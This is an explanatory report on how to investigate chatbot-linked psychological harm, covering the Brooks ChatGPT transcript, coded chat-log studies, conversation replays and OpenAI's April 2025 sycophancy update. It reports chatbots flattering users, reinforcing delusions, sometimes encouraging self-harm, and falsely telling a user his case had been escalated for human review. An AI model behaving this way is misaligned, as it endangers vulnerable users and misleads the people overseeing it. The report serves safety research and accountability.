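A company that runs a chatbot should add several records to this list. The most important is the memory's contents at every turn, with the date the service wrote, changed or deleted each note. Classifier scores are hard to interpret without the threshold that applied that day. The company should also keep every flag and what a reviewer did about it, any warnings or break reminders that appeared on screen, and the user's emails to support.

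### Timeline, codes and turning points

The investigator then puts the messages, the log entries and known events outside the chat into one timeline. Servers often record universal time, so a message logged at nine in the morning may have been sent at two in the morning by a user in Los Angeles. The local hour matters because lost sleep can be both a sign and a trigger of mania. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a chatbot reassures a young woman, "You're not crazy." She had lost her brother three years before, hoped that the chatbot could bring him back digitally, and had already gone without sleep. Without that history, an investigator could mistake the chatbot's message for the start of her trouble.

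Next, readers code the messages, which means marking each one for features defined in a written scheme. A good definition also covers what to leave out. Moore and colleagues give examples of what does and does not fit each of their codes. In their scheme, a chatbot message counts as a claim to be sentient if it contains "I love you", but not if it merely contains "I understand what you are saying".

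They developed the scheme from the same logs they later coded, starting with 53 codes and ending with 28. This is a sensible way to describe unfamiliar material, but a company that already suspects a cause should settle its definitions before counting. Otherwise, it may keep adjusting them until they confirm its suspicion.

A second reader should code a sample without seeing the first reader's marks. The share of messages on which the two agree can be deceptive when a feature is rare. Two readers who each marked one message in 100 at random would still agree on 98% of messages. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

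κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which the readers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If kappa is low for a code such as "encourages self-harm", its definition needs revising before anyone relies on the count.

Finally, the investigator marks the turning points. A turning point can be a message after which the user or the chatbot began to behave differently, or a moment when a better reply might have changed what followed. The driver's case has at least three candidates: the day the service saved the note, the change of model version, and the evening of the last reply. The investigator can use the coded messages to check whether the praise really increased in week 9 or the reader only remembers it that way.

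### Steven Adler's analysis of the Brooks conversations

The best-known outside analysis of a single transcript concerns Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, then 47, with no history of mental illness. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, read about Brooks in The New York Times and contacted him. Brooks gave Adler the full transcript and, Futurism reported, permission to study it. The conversation lasted 21 days. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours.

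*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. ChatGPT urged him to report the weaknesses to the National Security Agency. It also presented signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

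Adler then ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on the transcript. OpenAI had developed them with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional well-being and made them public in March 2025. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with the user and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique.

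These rates show that a tool available to OpenAI could have detected the pattern, but not that OpenAI detected it at the time. Adler ran the classifiers himself, months later, so his statement that the company's safety tooling "repeatedly flags" ChatGPT's messages to Brooks is not evidence that OpenAI received flags and ignored them. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but only the activity log could confirm whether there was a signal at the time. The same doubt applies to the flags in the Raine complaint.

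The rates also need to be compared with those for ordinary conversations. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet may also get steady agreement, and rightly so. If the same classifiers marked 60% of ordinary replies for agreement, 85% would be much less striking than if they marked 5%. A sample of 200 messages also cannot show how the chatbot's behaviour changed over the three weeks unless the messages were spread across that period. Still, the rates fit what Adler found by reading, and readers can largely judge the quoted messages about saving the world without a classifier.

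### What ChatGPT wrote about its own safeguards

When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion, he told it to report the matter to OpenAI, and it said it would escalate the conversation for review. When he asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later it described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Adler knew from his years at the company that ChatGPT could not trigger a review, but he told Nolan that the messages were so convincing that he asked OpenAI to confirm this.

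An investigator should therefore check a chatbot's description of its own system like any other output. The transcript appears to document an escalation that never took place. Only the log can show whether an automatic classifier had flagged Brooks for some other reason.

The false statements are themselves also a finding, because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025 and had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

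Brooks later contacted OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, warned that others might be less lucky, and offered the full transcript. After an automated screening message, a reply addressed to him explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the Trust and Safety team or the legal team. The next reply was a generic message about the chatbot's tendency to make things up, and it suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down.

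The chat transcript contains none of this correspondence, which is the clearest evidence in the case of how the company responded to a warning. Adler's analysis could include it because Brooks was alive to supply it. After a death, the investigator has to search the support system separately, and the dead person may have written from an email address other than the one on the account.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, a month after Adler's post (Michigan Public, 2026), so he now has a financial interest in how people read the transcript. That makes the company's own log more valuable as a check, though it doesn't change what the messages contain.

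### The logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues studied 19 chat logs containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One log accounts for almost a third of the messages. Most of the conversations for which the model is known were with GPT-4o. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited people to upload their logs through a survey, which they advertised publicly, on a private social media site and by word of mouth. They received other logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred some of the participants.

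There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used a version of Google's Gemini 3. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched the code's definition. A message usually needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, but the codes about harm and a few others required at least 9.

To check the model, the researchers took 20 messages for each of the 28 codes, ten that it had marked and ten at random. Three people coded each message without seeing the model's answer. Gemini and the human majority agreed on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. By chance they would have agreed on about 48.9%, so:

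κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The three people reached a kappa of 0.61 among themselves, so the model did nearly as well as another person would have. But its mistakes were mostly false positives. It found 183 of the 191 messages that the human majority marked, but it also marked 116 that the majority rejected, so nearly four in ten of its marks were wrong. Its detection rate is also inflated, because half of the sample consisted of messages it had already chosen. Among the random messages, it missed six of the 25 that the majority marked.

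Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked for suicide and self-harm and 82 of the 133 marked for violence. They then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages. After suicidal thoughts, it acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The chatbot sometimes did more than one of these, so the figures total more than 100%.

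These percentages are based on only 69 cases. The researchers' formula pulls each rate slightly towards the average for all messages, in effect by adding two imaginary cases to the real ones. Reversing that adjustment shows that 9.9% represents seven of the 69 cases, since 7 / (69 + 2) ≈ 9.9%, and 56.4% represents 40. Only three participants had five or more messages with suicidal thoughts, so most of the 69 must come from a few people.

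People checked the users' messages more carefully than the replies. In the test sample, a majority of the human reviewers agreed with Gemini on only three of the ten messages it had marked as facilitating self-harm. At that rate, two or three of the seven cases would remain. The error rate may well be lower for replies that come straight after a suicidal message, and ten messages are far too few to measure it. With only seven cases, people could have settled the question by reading every reply.

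The 56.4% figure may make the chatbots look worse than they were. Three messages usually include only two replies, and a chatbot that had recommended a crisis line just before those messages would count as having failed to recommend one.

The paper's introduction and a chart report that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but one sentence in the results puts it at 17%. The higher figure is almost certainly the intended one. Moore and colleagues repeat 33.3% in their online summary, alongside a rate of 16.7% for *discouraging* violence, which appears to have been used by mistake in the results. The formula also gives 33.3% for encouragement, 28 / (82 + 2), and 16.7% for discouragement, 14 / (82 + 2). But the 28 cases of encouragement also rest on Gemini's marks, and people upheld only three of ten for that code as well, so the true share could be well under a third.

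The study's result on long conversations is also easy to misread. A message of romantic interest, from either side, predicted that more than twice as many messages would follow. The calculation compares messages that come equally far through their conversations. If two messages each come halfway through, the one with more messages after it is in the longer conversation. The result therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but not whether they keep people talking or appear because people have already been talking for a long time.

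### How this evidence can mislead

An investigator who knows that the user died tends to see warnings throughout the transcript. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events and told only some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged the outcome more predictable than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. A company can reduce this bias by removing the last days from the transcripts and mixing them with transcripts of users who came to no harm. Clinicians who don't know the outcomes can then rate the danger and write the reply they would have wanted the chatbot to give. If they rate the two groups alike, the warnings were probably less obvious at the time than they seem in hindsight.

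Either side in a dispute can also mislead with accurate excerpts. Adler has pointed out that AI companies are more likely to publish "materials that reflect positively upon the company", in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University. Plaintiffs' lawyers have the opposite incentive. Anyone who quotes a transcript should give the date and the surrounding messages, and explain how they chose the passage. Anyone who counts dangerous replies should also give the total number of replies, because ten among 20 would point to a different fault from ten among 20,000, though even one may be enough to do harm.

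Some conversations are missing altogether. Five of the 19 participants supplied only one conversation. Users delete chats, and someone who is ashamed or afraid may delete the worst ones first. Users also talk to other chatbots. Brooks broke free of his delusion with help from Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's records don't include that conversation. An investigator can find missing conversations by comparing the conversation identifiers in the company's log with those in the family's export, and should also search the user's devices for other chatbots.

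People who come forward because they were harmed are also an unusual group. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which is about 560,000 of the 800 million it then had. Michigan Public noted that NPR could not verify the estimate. Nineteen volunteers cannot represent so many people. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why all the remaining logs contain some. They found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but users who came to no harm may have received just as much. They warn against using their codes to tell delusional conversations from others. A company could apply the same codes to a random sample of its conversations to find out which behaviours are more common before harm.

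Automated coders have particular trouble with tone and fiction. In the study, Gemini marked the reply "Roger that, Commander Data" as an expression of friendship. It labeled a chatbot's plea to a user in danger of self-harm as an attempt to prevent violence against someone else. Another message contrasted blowing up fake worlds in a game with a supposedly real device that "only fires when it's supposed to". Gemini marked this message, which the researchers called a borderline case, as facilitating violence, and one of the three human readers agreed.

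Better definitions can fix some of these errors, but a user can come to believe a fiction partway through a conversation. One participant began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A coder that sees only three earlier messages is unlikely to notice such a change, but a person who reads the whole log might find the week when the user began writing to the character instead of about it.

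## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the conversation

After reading the sleepless driver's records, the investigator is left with two plausible causes, the saved note and the new model version. To test one, the investigator can replay the conversation with only that factor changed, for example by removing the note, and check whether the dangerous reply becomes less common.

Reading a transcript may not be enough to identify what caused the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of failed runs by AI agents, the best language models identified the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time. An agent usually settles on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. A clinician reading a chat may do better than a language model reading an agent's log, but could still mistake the worst message for the cause because it stands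 out.

### How a replay works

The investigator chooses a turn *k*, just before a reply that looks dangerous, and then works through four steps:

1. Rebuild the model's full input at turn *k* from the activity log.
2. Generate many new replies with nothing changed.
3. Change one condition, such as the model version, the system prompt or the memory, and generate as many again.
4. Ask readers who don't know which replies came from which condition to mark the harmful ones, then compare the rates.

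A classifier threshold is easier to test. The investigator can apply a new threshold to the scores already in the log and count the extra flags. The investigator needs to generate new replies only if a flag would have changed what the model received.

Shortening the earlier conversation before replaying it saves money, but it can change how the chatbot behaves. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared replies to full conversations with replies to a compressed version of the same history, and the behaviour differed materially in 30.8% of cases.

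Step 2 is necessary even though the company already has the original reply. Investigators pick a recorded reply because it was bad, and a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a second attempt will often be better by chance. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed passages from 18 of the 19 logs described in the previous section. GPT-4o had written about two thirds of the recorded replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, the rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the recordings, and the rate of facilitating harm was 6.7%, compared with 11.7%. They had expected this because they had selected passages in which the chatbot behaved badly. Almost any model, including the faulty one, will therefore look like an improvement if its new reply is compared with the recorded one.

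The replay also has to match the live service. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI used replays to forecast the behaviour of new models. The researchers cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. Most forecasts came within two to five times the rate later measured in real use. The worst forecast was for a kind of cheating with the browser tool, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, and much less to changes in what users wrote. An investigator should therefore rebuild the service as it ran at the time of the conversation, including its settings and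 surrounding code.

### The difference and its margin of error

Suppose the investigator generates 200 replies to the driver's last message with the saved note and 200 without it. The figures are as invented as the driver. Readers judge 48 replies harmful with the note (24%) and 12 without it (6%), a difference of 18 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance if the investigator repeated the test, is:

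SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

SE = √[(0.24 × 0.76)/200 + (0.06 × 0.94)/200] ≈ 0.035

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 11 to 25 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The interval does not account for anything besides chance, such as mistakes by the readers, and it concerns only one message to one man.

In the same figures, harmful replies are four times as common with the note, so R = 4 in the earlier formula for deaths, (R − 1)/R. If the note never prevents a harmful reply, there is a 75% chance that the one the driver received would not have occurred without the note.

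Even with the note, 76% of the new replies are harmless, so a company that reruns a fatal conversation once and gets a harmless reply has learned very little. Detecting rare faults takes far more samples. If none of 200 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would be a serious fault in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Testing many turns can also produce false positives. An investigator who tests 40 turns where the note makes no difference should expect about two of them to show an apparent effect by chance.

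### Two changes that fail only together

Testing the note and the new model version in all four combinations, with 200 replies each, might give these invented rates of harmful replies:

| | Without the saved note | With the saved note |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 4% | 5% |
| New model version | 6% | 24% |

One team could have tested the new version without saved notes and found a rise of two points. Another could have tested the memory feature on the old version and found a rise of one. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so both teams would have approved their change. Statisticians call the extra harm from the combination an interaction:

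(24 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 17 points

Its 95% interval is about 9 to 25 points, wider than the interval for a simple difference of that size because all four rates contribute error.

Both changes contributed to the rise, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause. Shah divides the rise between them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. The note adds 1 percentage point if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its share is 9.5. The new version's share is 10.5. Together they account for the whole rise from 4% to 24%. An engineer may care more that undoing either change brings the rate back to about 5%.

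The table also shows why it is better to start with the failing combination and remove one change at a time, since adding one change to the safe combination reveals almost nothing. Anthropic had a similar experience in April 2026, when it added an instruction to its coding product that limited the length of replies. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction damaged the quality of the code "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers then removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation, and one test showed a 3% drop. OpenAI also suspected a combination of changes in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

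xAI used ablation after its chatbot Grok posted offensive messages in July 2025, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's statement, which names three instructions as responsible, including one to reply "just like a human". It gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed.

Ablation can also miss a real cause. If the model's training and a line in the system prompt are each enough to produce flattery, the flattery will continue after the line is removed, and the investigator may wrongly rule the line out. Testing all the combinations guards against this too, but ten possible causes with two settings each would make 1,024 combinations, so investigators still have to narrow the list by reading first.

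A long conversation can itself be one of the interacting factors. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) wrote a 116-turn conversation between ChatGPT and an invented user who comes to believe that he lives in a simulation. They then sent the same worrying messages to five models, after showing them none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. People rated the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, because the model used what the user had already disclosed as grounds for concern. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a long history makes every model worse. The study used a single invented user and collected only one reply for most combinations, so the exact scores matter less than the fact that the two models' scores moved in opposite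 directions.

### Replies already in the record

A replay that starts late in a conversation tends to understate the effect of a cause that acted early, because the input includes the faulty model's own earlier replies. If a new version began to flatter the driver in week 9, the input in week 16 may contain a lot of flattery. An older version given the same input will tend to flatter him too, so the two versions will look more alike than they were.

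The New York Times replayed parts of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT for an August 2025 article, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Its reporters gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and had them write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. But when Brooks described his theory to Gemini in a new conversation, it put the chance that the theory was true at close to 0%. The test shows that other chatbots would continue his delusion once ChatGPT had built it up, but not whether they would have started it.

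Anthropic runs a similar test, called prefilling, on its own models. It takes real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles that users shared through a feedback button, and has a newer model continue them partway through. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. On single messages that showed a clear risk, the two had scored 98.6% and 97.2%, so a test without conversation history would have shown little difference between them. Anthropic notes that prefilling measures whether a model can recover from a bad conversation, not how it would have behaved from the start.

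*DelusionEval* tested how a model's replies change when it receives more of the earlier conversation. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of that rise may be because only some conversations were long enough to include.

An investigator can partly correct for the influence of inherited replies by replaying the conversation from several points, including some before the suspected fault began, or by editing the history. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's recorded messages, and had the model write all its later replies again. They tested 237 conversations in which a model had done worse on a task, such as a maths problem, than when it received the whole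 task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final answer. Most individual replacements made no difference, which suggests that a few replies cause much of the drop in performance.

That 63.7% probably overstates the effect. Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by luck. They limited this by setting the models' randomness to the minimum. Removing old replies also shortens the input, which might have explained the improvement, but they ruled this out in a separate test. They replaced all the earlier replies with neutral filler, once in a short form and once at the original length, and both versions gave almost identical gains.

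No laboratory appears to have published a replay of a conversation that preceded a death. The test on Brooks's conversation and *DelusionEval* come closest, and both used logs shared by people who survived.

### Simulating the user

Once the chatbot's replies change, it is unrealistic to keep the user's messages the same. If the chatbot had urged the driver to rest in week 9, he might have argued, agreed or closed the app, and his recorded next message would make little sense. To continue the conversation, the investigator needs a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to write what such a person might write.

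Simulated users let researchers study whole conversations under different conditions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used them to track how delusional language builds up. The build-up weakened substantially when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user's latest message was. But a language model also wrote the user's half of these conversations, so the result depends on how well it imitated real users.

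Several comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested 31 simulators against 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users tend to miss the friction that real users bring to a conversation, which can make a chatbot look better than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model that played the customer in a set of retail tasks, and success rates moved by up to nine points. An error of that size would equal half the 18-point effect in the driver's case.

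Those studies concern practical tasks, and the evidence on simulating people in distress is more favourable. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees each described a patient with a condition they knew well, then interviewed four simulators of that patient for 15 minutes each. The newest simulator scored 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. But *VERA-MH* (2026), a project that tests chatbots' safety with simulated users, warns against relying on clinicians' ratings of realism, because clinicians know how patients talk in therapy and people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot. Simulating a convincing patient in a short interview is also very different from simulating a particular man over four months.

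A fixed script removes the need to choose a simulator. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same 30 messages from an invented user who slides into psychosis. Any differences between the conversations must come from the models, but the scripted user gets worse no matter how good the replies are. For an investigation, it seems best to use several simulators and trust only results that hold for all of them. The company could also test each simulator by giving it the first twelve weeks of the real transcript and comparing its messages for the thirteenth week with the user's.

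### Safety over long simulated conversations

Salmani and Lewis (September 2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used simulated users to test three models whose weights are public, so that no company could change them during the experiment. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pressing for an answer. The classifier Llama Guard 4 marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

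In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch up to the eleventh message, the chatbot's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. Long conversations have too many branches to follow, so for those they ran 2,500 single paths for each model and request, up to the chatbot's 51st reply. The table gives the share of safe replies.

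| Model | Request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall came within the first six replies. All six rows declined, while the user's goal stayed the same throughout. A single transcript could not establish this pattern, because the user's worsening state might explain the whole decline.

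The cause of the decline is less clear because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies all grew together, as Salmani and Lewis point out. Over time, the classifier marked more of the simulated user's messages as safe while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse, which is evidence against the idea that the user simply pushed harder. But a polite follow-up question can still pursue the same harmful goal. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral text, as Li and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

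The study also differs from the conversations that companies investigate after a death or injury. It used two requests and one automated judge, and its user was an adversary who wanted forbidden information. A despairing or elated person may disclose much more than that user did, without pressing the chatbot nearly as hard. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, such disclosures made the safer models more careful.

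### When the model no longer exists

Nicholls and colleagues note that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. They tested the original May 2024 release, which was less flattering than the 2025 versions, so their scores may understate how badly those later versions behaved.

Only the company can solve this problem, by keeping a copy of the exact model and the software around it along with the account's records. If it has lost the model, it can still replay the conversation with the current one. That shows whether current users are in the same danger, but it cannot show why the original model replied as it did.

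### From a changed reply to a changed outcome

A replay produces only text, so it can show that the saved note made a harmful reply to the driver more likely, but not what he would have done after a better reply.

Suppose that 90% of people in his state would drive after an encouraging reply and 70% would after a warning, a difference of 20 points. Removing the note makes encouraging replies 18 points less common. If warnings replace them, the share who drive would fall by 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036, or 3.6 points. The 18-point figure comes from the replay, but the 20-point figure is a guess that more samples would not improve. Evidence for it has to come from studies of how real people respond to warnings or, for this man in particular, from a psychological autopsy.

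## Causes in the model and its training

In the invented example of the sleepless driver, harmful replies became common in the replay only when the new model version had the saved note in its input. The company could delete the note in a minute, but fixing the model might require retraining it, and every other product that used the same version would need the fix too.

A *model cause* is a trained model's tendency to write a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of message. Training stores this tendency in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies, so it would appear in any product built on the model. For example, other companies build apps on OpenAI's models, and a model that flatters ChatGPT's users will probably flatter theirs. Grok's claims about South Africa in May 2025 had a different kind of cause, because they followed a change to the system prompt, which is part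 of the product.

Investigators can test whether the model contributed by running it without the product's system prompt, memory and other additions. If the harmful replies continue, at least part of the cause is in the model. If they stop, the model may still have a harmful tendency that needs a trigger, such as the new version's sensitivity to the driver's saved note. The product can also hide a tendency. If a system prompt forbids flattery, for instance, the flattery may return when somebody edits the prompt.

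### How reward signals shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem on the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025, briefly describes its post-training. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, which matters most when two signals rank replies differently.

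Human preferences often enter through a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from pairs of replies to predict which one people would choose. It commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two replies. Suppose that raters compare replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points higher. A standard form of reinforcement learning changes the odds of an agreeable reply like this:

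new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the difference in reward, and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model. If the model initially agreed with users 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. With β at 10, the new odds are 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, so the model agrees 65% of the time. This invented example shows how raters' slight preference for agreement can make a model agree much more often, without anyone asking for it.

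*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism in general. It shows that whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the covariance, in the starting model, between endorsing the user's belief and earning reward. To a first approximation, an engineer only has to check whether replies that endorse the belief receive a higher average reward than replies that do not. Such differences in reward were common in the paper's experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing is a penalty on agreement.

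Evidence also suggests that raters favor replies that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which raters were more likely to choose such replies. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Anthropic tested reward models on 266 common misconceptions in 2023 and found that they sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed the misconception to a correct one.

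### The April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

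OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The formula above shows how that can happen. Suppose the starting model and β are the same as before, the primary signal scores a frank reply one point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery.

| Changes included | Flattering reply's lead in reward | Flattering replies after training |
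|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.001% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 0.06% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 3% |
| All three | +0.2 | 65% |

As in the driver's case, testing one change at a time would miss the problem. The real changes were more complicated because they included memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

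OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One user reported telling ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

### The decision to launch

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. The update generally did well on automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off.

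None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, though the Model Spec listed it as behaviour to avoid. Such a test was feasible, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh favourable metrics against testers' unease. It launched the model because users had responded well, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so it was likely to do well whether or not its replies were good for users. The other evaluations did not cover sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only direct evidence about it.

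OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers, although testers may dislike a new tone for many reasons, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague impression would rarely release anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's decision to overrule the vibe checks the biggest miss.

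The decision to launch the model was a contributing factor because it exposed ChatGPT's users to the model's tendency to flatter. That tendency already existed, so the decision was not a model cause. The lack of an evaluation for flattery is a better candidate for a root cause, because without one OpenAI could have released other flattering models too.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

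### What the New York Times found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their November 2025 investigation, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI had built many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. A version that staff called HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI later withdrew HH and returned to a version from late March, called GG.

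The two accounts agree on the main fault in training but differ on much of the rest.

| Possible cause | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on replies that users liked | Named as a likely cause | Named as the culprit |
| Weakened primary reward | Named | Omitted |
| Memory | Possible factor in some cases | Mentioned only as a feature under improvement |
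| No sycophancy evaluation at launch | Named | Named |
| Testers' doubts overruled | Named, as a vague impression | Named, as a warning about sycophancy |
| Importance of daily return | Omitted, apart from "usage patterns" in A/B tests | Named |
| Sycophancy in the March version | Omitted | Named |

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. But three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both statements can be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally and the launch review did not record it. The dated Slack messages would show who knew what before the release. If nobody had recognised the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a better test, but if a team had identified it and been overruled, the company also needed to reconsider who could stop a launch.

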